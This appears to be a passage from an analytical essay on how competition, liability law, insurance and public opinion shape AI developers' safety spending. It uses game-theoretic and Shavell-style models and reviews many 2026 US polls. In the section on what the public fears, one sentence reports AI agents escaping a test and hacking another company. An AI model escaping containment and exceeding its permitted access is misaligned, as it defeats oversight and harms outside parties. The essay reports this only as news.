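Governments have no customers to lose, but they may care much more than companies do about who wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn more about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt its rival as well as itself.

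Greater enmity never makes the race safer, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Russia might trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Britain probably would not.

However, the danger can be greatest when a hostile state is somewhat behind rather than level with the leader, because it has a real chance of winning but only if it cuts corners. The leader may then take more risks too. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that has drawn level has less need to gamble. In Armstrong and colleagues' result for known capabilities, by contrast, a larger lead always allows the leader to be safer, until it is fully safe.

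Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can also increase the overall risk. If an advance makes a powerful system less likely to fail, a state may deploy that system instead of a weaker and safer one. They also find that beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the overall risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case made by people who want the United States to race China, including the claim that the survival of the free world depends on the result, though the paper disputes that a race to AGI has begun. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, officials who believed the strongest version of the case for racing would have an enmity close to 1, and a leader would then need an enormous lead before choosing full safety.

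Public fear could therefore push governments to slow down if people are afraid of AI itself, or to speed up if they are afraid of another country's AI.

### When safety wins customers

In race models, safety generally slows a company down. One reply is that safety can also attract customers, so that companies compete to be safer, in a "race to the top". This works only if customers can recognise the safer product, and Askell and colleagues doubt that they can. Still, even a modest reward for safety could change a race.

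A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how. Suppose that safety wins back a fraction w of the ground it costs, so that a team's score is c − (1 − w)s. The leader's level of safety becomes

s = min(1, Δ/((1 − w) × e))

With the earlier lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, a w of one half is enough to raise the leader's safety from 0.5 to 1. Customers only have to reward safety enough that the follower no longer gains by undercutting the leader, and this reward can be less than what a firm loses by being safe.

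Competition most plausibly makes firms more careful when the buyer would suffer the harm and notice it quickly. A business whose coding assistant deletes its files will soon look for a different one, and may tell other businesses why.

Customers are a much weaker check on a company when its product harms other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which a buyer can use to invade other people's privacy or suppress their political speech. Safeguards against such uses don't benefit that buyer, so a company that adds them may not recover the cost. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition for this reason. Similarly, a biased tool for predicting risk in criminal justice hurts the people accused of crimes, not the authorities that buy it.

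Customers also learn a lot about safety from accidents, which is too late if the accident is catastrophic or irreversible. A sudden leap in ability could also give one company enough of an advantage that it no longer needed to care what customers thought. A race to the top is therefore most likely on everyday faults in products with real competitors, and least likely on the dangers that most worry Shah and his critics.

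A careful company might still influence its rivals directly. In the Chicago model, if one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that raises its safety above Δ/e loses the race. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether rivals respond to a cautious company by slowing down or by trying to overtake it.

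Rivals also have to believe the promise, which is easier if a law binds every company. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that this may be why companies in a race sometimes ask for regulation, since common rules would reduce the pressure on each to sacrifice safety to keep up.

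## The view that firms cut corners even without rivals

If the rival in the example went out of business, the managers could finish the last six weeks of tests without losing ground, but they would still have to decide whether the tests were worth the money. Economists have long argued that a firm spends on safety only to prevent harm it expects to pay for, which can be far less than the harm it might do. Sociologists add that deadlines and habit can gradually weaken even precautions that would pay for themselves.

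### How much safety a firm buys

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) considers someone who can spend x on care to lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of spending for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm that expects to pay for only part of h counts only that part, so it spends too little on care. The model includes no competitors, so this underspending doesn't depend on a race.

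Take an invented developer with no rivals, whose product could cause an accident that does $10 billion of harm. If it spends nothing on safety, the chance of the accident is 10%. If it spends x million dollars, the chance is

p = 0.1 × e^(−x/10)

Each further $10 million therefore removes about 63% of the risk that is left. Let L be what the accident would cost the firm itself, in millions. The firm wants the smallest possible value of

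x + 0.1 × e^(−x/10) × L

One more million lowers the risk by about a tenth of its current level, so the firm stops when a tenth of p × L is worth exactly a million. At that point p = 10/L, and

x = 10 × ln(L/100)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| What the accident would cost the firm | Safety spending | Chance of accident | Spending plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm: $10 billion | $46 million | 0.1% | $56 million |
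| A tenth of it: $1 billion | $23 million | 1% | $123 million |
| A tenth, plus $2 billion from public anger | $34 million | 0.33% | $67 million |

A firm that bears a tenth of the harm from an accident is ten times as likely to have one as a firm that bears all of the harm. Spending another $23 million on safety would prevent $90 million of expected harm, but most of that benefit would go to other people.

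Public anger, through lost sales or a lost licence, closes about half of the gap in spending and most of the gap in risk. Its effect depends on how much the firm already stands to lose. Each doubling of the potential loss, L, adds about $7 million of safety spending and halves the risk. An extra $2 billion of potential loss therefore adds about $11 million of spending at a firm that would otherwise lose $1 billion, but less than $2 million at a firm that already faces the full $10 billion. Fear of the public should thus improve safety most at firms that would pay little in court.

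The firm that spends $23 million may not be cutting a corner as defined earlier, because it can write a safety policy that calls for $23 million of work and follow it exactly. If the economic argument is right, firms will do too little safety work, and some of the shortfall will come from policies that require too little rather than from firms breaking their policies.

### Losses larger than the firm

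A firm cannot lose more than it is worth. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company treats it as a $100 million loss, because that is the most it can be made to pay. It may build a plant it should not build, and spend too little on running it safely.

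If the invented developer is worth $2 billion, full liability for the $10 billion accident makes it spend $30 million, which leaves a 0.5% risk. Public anger then adds nothing, because the damages would already take everything the firm has. Its owners have even less to fear, since shareholders usually lose only what they have invested. Hansmann and Kraakman write in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that this rule is generally acknowledged to encourage firms to take excessive risks.

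Shah's argument from self-interest does not cover the wide range of disasters that would bankrupt a firm without killing the people who run it. A firm that considers only its own losses has no reason to care whether such a disaster does $10 billion or $500 billion of harm.

### Harm that never reaches the firm

Victims also have to know whom to sue. In Shavell's 1983 model, the firm minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

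where q is the chance that victims sue, y is what the firm owns, and min(h, y) is whichever of the harm and the assets is smaller. If the developer could pay the full $10 billion but has only a 1 in 10 chance of facing a suit, its expected loss from an accident is $1 billion, and it spends $23 million as before. If it is also worth only $2 billion, the expected loss falls to $200 million. It then spends $7 million and leaves a 5% risk. At $100 million or less, it spends nothing.

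Some harms never reach court because they are spread thinly. If a million people each lose $50, the total loss is $50 million, but a lawsuit would cost each of them far more than $50. Other harms have several possible causes. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the loss. Suppose an AI model is behind 30% of a city's fraud cases and nobody can tell which ones. Each victim can show only a 30% chance that the model was involved, so its developer may never pay anything. Courts could instead make the developer pay 30% of the losses in every case, which would restore its incentive to take care if the courts could estimate the share correctly.

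Another remedy is to raise the damages when a firm is caught. A firm that pays only one time in ten would have to pay ten times the harm, or $100 billion for the $10 billion accident. Most firms could not pay that much, so limited assets weaken liability more when harm is harder to detect.

Much like the courts, the public rarely punishes a company for harm that people have not connected with it. Askell and colleagues mention the gradual loss of trust in online sources, which may be hard to blame on any one company, and harm to future generations, who cannot penalise anyone now. They expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing such harms.

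### How the law can raise the firm's stake

The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any accident that victims trace to it. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Shavell shows that this gives a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees it from liability. Suppose the court requires the $46 million of spending that is best for society. In the example, any firm worth more than about $3.7 billion would rather spend that amount than risk losing everything, even though the accident would do $10 billion of harm.

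Courts have difficulty knowing how much care was enough. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that liability law suits many of the harms that technologies such as autonomous vehicles might cause, but considers it weakest as a way to govern the development of frontier AI. Under proposals such as California's SB 1047, judges and juries would decide what care a developer owed to people harmed by its customers' misuse of a model. But Shavell finds that a firm unsure of the standard may take more care than necessary to be on the safe side, although it may give up on a standard that is far too strict.

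Compulsory insurance deals more directly with firms that cannot pay. At a risk of 0.1%, a fair premium for the $10 billion accident is $10 million, which a firm worth $2 billion can easily afford. If the premium rises and falls with the risk, the firm in effect pays for all of the harm, so it spends $46 million on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law that firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm, and says that requiring insurance can help. The law has to require insurance because a firm gains little by insuring against losses it would never have to pay.

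Insurance encourages a firm to take care only if insurers can see how careful it is. Otherwise the premium is the same whatever the firm does, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to be careful. An insurer can easily check that a factory has sprinklers, but it would find it much harder to tell whether a red team had done six weeks of serious work.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a scheme, modeled on the nuclear industry's, that would make AI developers strictly liable for critical accidents, but only up to a cap. It answers the concern that a cap could encourage carelessness by arguing that liability is already capped in practice, because nobody can collect more than a firm can pay.

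Regulators can also require safety spending directly. A rule that the developer spend at least $40 million would keep the risk at or below 0.18%, however little the firm expected to pay for an accident. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. AI developers probably know their own models better than regulators do, which favours liability. The chance that developers could not pay, or would never be sued, favours regulation. In Shavell's 1983 model, a combination of the two is generally best.

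### What a monopolist's customers reward

Customers can give a firm a reason to be safe even if no court does, but a monopolist does not respond equally to all of them. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, argues that prices do not reflect how much quality is worth to customers who would buy anyway. The monopolist responds to the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to pay the price.

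Suppose a firm without rivals could make its chatbot safer at a cost of $5 per customer. A hospital would pay $20 extra for the safer version, but a student who barely finds the chatbot worth its current price would pay only $2 extra. If the firm must charge both the same price and wants to keep the student, it can raise the price by only $2, which doesn't cover the $5 cost. It therefore leaves the safety feature out, even though the feature is worth $22 to the two customers together and would cost $10 to provide.

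The result can go the other way. In *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Ellison notes that a monopolist also tends to sell to fewer people, and the keen buyers who remain may want higher quality. If all buyers are alike, the monopolist chooses the best level of quality. Public fear could even make the marginal buyer the most demanding one. If people hesitate to buy an AI product because they fear it, a monopolist that wants their business has a strong reason to make it safer.

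All of this concerns safety that buyers can see and that protects the buyers themselves. In a 2005 survey, Shavell concludes that a firm will take no care if buyers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one and the firm is not liable, because it cannot charge more for taking care. He assumes perfect competition, but a monopolist could not charge more for care that buyers cannot see either.

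In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a single provider of a language model that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each business over the fee. If a safety improvement is worth $10 million to the agencies and the provider expects to capture half of that in higher fees, it will spend no more than $5 million on it. The provider may therefore invest less than would maximize the industry's total profit, even though it has no rival, while the competing agencies generally invest more than that.

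Tsoy's model covers everyday faults, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, but not catastrophes. It also assumes that accidents damage the agencies' reputations but not the provider's. If headlines about faulty chatbots named the provider, it would have more reason to invest in safety.

### Deadlines, confidence and mission

In the original example, the last six weeks of tests were worth $100 million to the company, and delay would cost it $60 million if no rival was close. Now suppose that the company would lose another $80 million if the model isn't out by the end of the quarter, because investors would withhold their next payment. Delay now costs $140 million, more than the tests are worth, so the managers skip them and release early.

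A launch date promised to customers can also lead a company to cut corners on safety. So can a bonus, especially if the manager who earns it expects to leave before anything goes wrong.

Overconfidence makes a firm careless even if it would pay for all the harm it causes. A developer that bears the full $10 billion, but believes an accident is ten times less likely than it really is, spends $23 million on safety and runs a 1% risk, the same as if it understood the risk but bore only a tenth of the harm. Higher damages would make it spend more without correcting its mistake. In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell shows that regulation can help here if the regulator knows something about the danger that firms underestimate.

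Belief in a mission can make people either hasty or careful. People who expect their AI to cure diseases may see every week of testing as a week in which patients die, and so want to hurry even if nobody else is building anything similar. They should be just as concerned about the strangers an accident would hurt, and if they are, the mission also gives them a reason to be careful. The danger is that they count the benefits to strangers in full but assume their good intentions make harm unlikely.

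### How warning signs become normal

Firms can also become less safe without anyone deciding to accept more risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which describes how engineers and managers at NASA came to accept damage to rocket seals before the space shuttle disaster of 1986. People notice something outside the limits they had set, examine it, and conclude that it is tolerable this time. When nothing goes wrong, they judge the next case against that exception instead of the original limit, so each step can seem reasonable to them.

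Shortly before a launch, an AI developer might find that its model sometimes gives dangerous chemical advice. Its policy calls for a full retest, but the team adds a filter and releases the model on time. No accident follows. When the next model has the same fault, the team lists it as a known issue, and a year later nobody remembers that the policy once required a retest.

A release without an accident is poor evidence that the shortcut was safe. Suppose that skipping the retest raises the risk of an accident from 0.1% to 1% per release. A firm that always skips it still has a 90% chance of getting through ten releases without an accident, compared with 99% for a firm that never does. The firm that skips it will probably see no accidents, and may well conclude that the retest was a waste of time.

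Developers may learn to be careful from small failures, as Shah hopes, but they can also learn that failures are survivable. Outsiders can do little to stop this if companies don't disclose the warning signs.

### Why a lone firm might be safer

The reply is that a firm without rivals has more to lose and can pay for a large safety staff out of its profits. Shavell's own theory partly supports this reply, since under strict liability a firm that could not pay for all the harm it caused takes more care as its assets grow.

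Even without a race, four developers worth $2 billion each would be more likely to cause the $10 billion accident than one developer worth $8 billion, assuming that any of them could cause it and would be fully liable. The single developer would spend $44 million on safety and run a risk of about 0.13%. The four would spend $30 million each, almost three times as much in total, yet the chance that at least one of them had an accident would be about 2%, or about 16 times as high.

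If an accident turns people against AI in general, a lone firm also bears the whole loss, while a firm with a quarter of the market bears only about a quarter of it. Public fear could therefore influence a monopolist more. But angry customers may be able to punish a monopolist only by giving up AI altogether or persuading politicians to act.

The reply assumes that the firm bears the cost of the harm it causes. A lone developer that judges the risk correctly will spend close to the ideal $46 million if an accident would be sudden and obvious, the courts would make the firm pay, and the damage would be smaller than its assets. But greater wealth doesn't give a firm more reason to prevent harm that stays hidden. If the $10 billion of harm had only a 1% chance of ending in a successful lawsuit, and the public never found out, a developer worth $100 billion would expect to lose $100 million from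 an accident and, by the formula, would spend nothing to prevent one.

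## What the public fears and how firmly it holds those views

Public anger can make an accident more damaging to a developer only if people worry about AI and keep worrying. Most Americans do worry. The Associated Press (AP) and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

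NORC picks its panel at random. Many online pollsters use volunteers instead and weight the answers so the sample matches the population by age, education and other traits. Weighting can't fully correct for volunteers who are unusual in other ways, such as how much they use AI.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63%, for February. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Only 19% called the pace about right, compared with 27% in the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The unsure may mostly be people who would otherwise have called the pace acceptable. Other polls vary more. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for an Economist/YouGov poll in May, while Gold (2026),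 in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

The choice of answers makes a bigger difference when pollsters ask whether AI is good or bad overall. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked people to choose between good and bad for society. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), produced with Bentley University, let people say that AI does equal amounts of good and harm. So did *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that asked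 1,320 adults in June and July about AI's effect on the country over ten years.

| Poll | Negative | Equal or no opinion | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, Post and Ipsos: good or bad for society | 57% | about 1% | 42% |
| Quinnipiac: harm or good in daily life | 55% | 11% | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley: harm, good or equal | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg: negative, positive or equal | 39% | 43% | 18% |

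When a poll offers a middle answer, fewer people choose either side, and the optimistic share falls more than the pessimistic share. The four questions cover different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about four in ten Americans hold a settled negative view of AI and that another fifth or so lean that way if pressed.

### What people are afraid of

Job loss is the most familiar worry. Gallup reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 71% expect the same over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. People are much calmer about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were very or somewhat concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete.

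Public fear of job losses gives a company little reason to finish its safety tests. A model that passes every test may replace more workers than one that fails, so people with this fear are more likely to want retraining, or less AI altogether, than more testing.

Misuse is closer to what the tests look for. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the highest share for any danger that The Pulse of NH lists. That answer could cover a criminal using AI to break into a bank or an AI system breaking in by itself. Americans had recently read about the second kind, because OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. In a September CBS News and YouGov poll that asked about the two separately, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would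 use them to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

How many people fear losing control of AI depends very much on the question. One-third of Americans told ABC, the Post and Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction. In *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours stricter AI rules, 84% of likely voters agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. That statement combines two claims, and a person who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to deal with it would probably still agree. AP-NORC asked about only one thing, and about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they could want this without thinking a loss of control at all likely.

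Voters asked to choose in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* leaned towards economic disruption as the greater worry. So the fear most relevant to catastrophe, though widespread, is probably not the main one.

Parents' fears are more concrete. Annenberg found that 61% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online, and 11% expected a positive one. Of the 13 areas covered in its two surveys, only personal privacy and data security did worse, at 69% negative. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one (57% to 16%). A company can test for much of what worries parents, for instance by checking how a chatbot talks to a child who mentions self-harm.

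People object to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, for different reasons. Quinnipiac found 65% against an AI data centre in their community. When it read opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of the reasons concerned what the AI would do, so the poll can't show how many opponents were also thinking about that. The University of Georgia surveyed 1,000 likely voters in the state in October, and 61% opposed building more data centres. According to *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026), published by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which ran the poll, opponents' main concerns were the environment, water and electricity, and life for people nearby.

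A headline figure for "concern about AI" doesn't distinguish between these fears. Some would push a developer to do more testing, but others wouldn't, even if they became much stronger.

### How much opinion has moved

Pew has asked the same question about AI in daily life since December 2022, when 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited. By August 2023, eight months or so after ChatGPT became famous, the figure was 52%. It then stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey up to June 2026, despite three years of rapid progress in AI.

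Other trends look less steady. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, partly because fewer people had no opinion. In December 2025 Fox News reported that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to about four in ten. These polls show that concern is large and lasting, but they do not consistently show it growing.

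Shah expected small failures to make developers more careful, and the incidents of summer 2026 are a rough test of whether they also affect public opinion. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, 36% of respondents said in August that AI was having a negative effect on society, and 39% said so in September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* calls the September figure the highest since the question began in March, but that poll covered only 1,277 adults, and chance could easily produce a three-point change. The share who think AI is moving too fast was also much the same in September as in Pew's February survey. People did notice the news, as 69% had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The news may have hardened the views of people who were already worried, which these questions would not show.

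Annenberg offers the best evidence on individuals because 1,241 people answered both its spring survey (17 February to 20 March) and its summer survey (16 June to 19 July). The correlation between the two sets of answers measures how stable people's views were. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place in the ranking from most to least negative, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI, which is closer to a matter of fact. People's opinions of AI were therefore about as stable as their reports of their own AI use.

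Over the same four months, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. But the share expecting AI to harm the country slipped from 42% to 39%, a change too small to mean much. Heavy users of AI were much less negative about its effect on the country than people who never used it (29% against 54%), but the two groups opposed data centres almost equally (60% and 64%). Counting protests against data centres as fear of AI would therefore probably overstate that fear.

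Party loyalty can also move opinion. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 volunteers between 5 July and 1 August 2026. In late 2024, before the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while the national total had barely changed. Support for strict regulation differed less by party, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

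Polls disagree about which generation worries most about AI. Gallup found that adults under 30 were the most likely to think AI does more harm than good (47%), and younger people were also more likely to tell AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. In AIPI's poll, however, concern rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those over 64. Quinnipiac found hardly any difference between most generations.

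### One data centre, two questions

AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels on 10–11 June 2026. The results show how much an answer can depend on the alternative offered. One question gave voters a choice between a ban on new data centres in their community and data centres with no AI-specific regulation. Another replaced the second option with data centres whose AI systems would be subject to "guardrails", which could include safety requirements, security standards, protections against extreme risks, and help for workers who lose their jobs.

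| Alternative to a ban | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for the ban fell by a third overall, and by 18 to 20 percentage points among Democrats (63% to 44%), Republicans (49% to 29%) and independents (59% to 41%). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules.

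That may be right for the 19% who moved. But the guardrails would not lower electricity bills or make cooling fans quieter, which is what opponents usually complain about. Some respondents may have preferred an option that sounded like a compromise. They had also already answered about 20 questions on AI policy, many of which described dangers such as bioweapons and loss of control, so AI safety was on their minds as it might not be at a planning meeting. AIPI also appears to have asked the same people both questions, so they could see the contrast. Giving each version to a random half of the sample would have been a cleaner test. A third version, offering data centres that paid for their own power supply, would have shown whether safety rules had any special appeal.

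The swing was more than twice as large when AIPI asked about a ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed that they would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore both truthfully claim that voters side with them by more than three to one.

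The one consistent finding across the questions is that few people want no rules at all. Only 8% chose that option over mandatory safety measures.

### Support for rules and distrust of those who would apply them

Majorities also favor stronger AI regulation in polls that don't use AIPI's wording. Annenberg found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling group, reports that 66% want more regulation, including a majority of Republicans, and 12% want less. When Rutgers offered a choice between strict regulation and "minimal regulation to promote innovation", 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal.

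The size of the majority varies. AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found between 59% and 78% in favour. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found more support, with 89% of 1,690 adults in favour of independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Verasight, a polling company that paid for this survey itself, reported only degrees of support and opposition, with nobody unsure. AIPI gave the opposing argument and let people say they didn't know. Its closest question, on a bill to require safety tests before release, got 71% support and 13% opposition. That is still a large majority, but the 71% figure is a better guide to how much support might survive a campaign by the industry.

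These questions closely resemble the case of the six weeks of tests. Most people would evidently want a company to finish the tests, and they do not want to leave that decision to the company. Voters polled by AIPI preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

Few people trust companies to handle AI responsibly. Gallup reports that 27% trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In a May poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, though 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. When companies propose rules for themselves, 43% of Verasight's respondents think the rules are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% think they are mainly meant to protect the public. The distrust dates back to at least 2023, when 82% of voters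 in an AIPI poll did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

The government is not much more popular. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. In a December Fox News poll, voters split almost evenly over whether the industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee AI. Navigator Research found the most trust in independent experts from outside government and industry, and Shah would also place the auditors outside both.

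So people want binding rules but doubt the officials who would write them. A company could argue that officials would regulate AI badly, and many voters who fear AI would find that plausible.

### Slower, but ahead of China

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026. Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which seems to conflict with wanting to slow it down.

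The public's wishes to slow AI down at home and to be ahead of China are compatible if the United States has a long lead, or if China slows down as well. But Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June, reports that only 12% of Americans think the United States is more advanced in AI, while 36% think China is. If the 36% are right, the United States could slow down and still move ahead only if China slowed down even more.

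Most people probably do not weigh caution against staying ahead, because pollsters usually ask about each separately. When asked to choose, large majorities pick caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and 80% chose the careful approach, while 20% chose rapid advancement. However, both questions make caution easy to choose, because hardly anyone opposes "safe and responsible" development and neither question mentions its possible downsides.

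Voters are much more likely to prioritize competition with rival countries when the alternative is less attractive. AIPI asked voters which goal mattered more in AI policy, and 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while only 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. The same voters might therefore support either a politician who restrained AI companies for safety or one who directed them towards a national effort to beat China.

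Support for caution may weaken when voters also hear an argument about China. AIPI asked voters about shared international safety standards and told them that opponents feared slowing down while adversaries like China continued without restrictions. Support was 55% and opposition 26%, the weakest result among the proposals that AIPI asked voters to support or oppose. The reason may instead be that many Americans dislike binding their country to others, as a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May suggests. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 51% wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% preferred to act alone. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to mention China to only a random half of the sample.

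Most people also give beating China a lower priority than the strongest advocates of racing assume. Pew found that 43% of Americans, and 54% of Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half rated competing with China that highly, while about eight in ten did so for keeping AI under human control. These polls suggest that the American public's enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, is moderate.

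### Why worried people keep using AI

Concern has not stopped people from using AI. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. Half of all Americans in the latest survey were worried about AI, and so were 48% of those who used it every day. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows daily personal use rising from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025. (Annenberg is an exception. The share of its sample using AI almost every day fell from 22% in the spring to 16% in the summer.)

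One reason is that people judge AI differently for themselves and for society. In the October poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. A worker who fears that AI will destroy jobs won't save any by giving up a chatbot, and may fall behind colleagues who keep using one. Companies in a race face much the same problem. Some workers also have to use AI, with 31% of employed adults telling Rutgers that their job requires it.

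People also use AI without trusting it very far. Quinnipiac found that 51% had used it to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. In a Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

Heavy users of AI in Annenberg's survey were far less negative about it than non-users. Familiarity may reduce worry somewhat, but people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so the gap doesn't show that use changed anyone's mind.

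Fear that does not reduce use costs a company little in sales, unless worried customers switch to a rival.

### What people know

The public knows little about AI. When Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they scored 48% on average, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge a particular model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

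Lack of knowledge about AI does not necessarily explain people's fear of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But people rated their own knowledge, and the Rutgers test gives some reason to doubt those ratings. Shah's banking model requires only that the public want competent people to do the checking, and the polls show fairly clearly that it does.

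### Other countries

Americans are unusually distrustful, so their opinions are a poor guide to the rest of the world's. Stanford HAI reports that 59% of people across the countries surveyed in 2025 thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. In India, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points in a year and excitement by two.

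On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and in Indonesia 76% did. A separate Pew survey of 25 countries found more trust in the European Union to regulate AI effectively (a median of 53%) than in the United States (37%) or China (27%). Fear may therefore lead more easily to support for regulators outside America, even though many of the companies that need regulating are American.

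### How much the issue weighs

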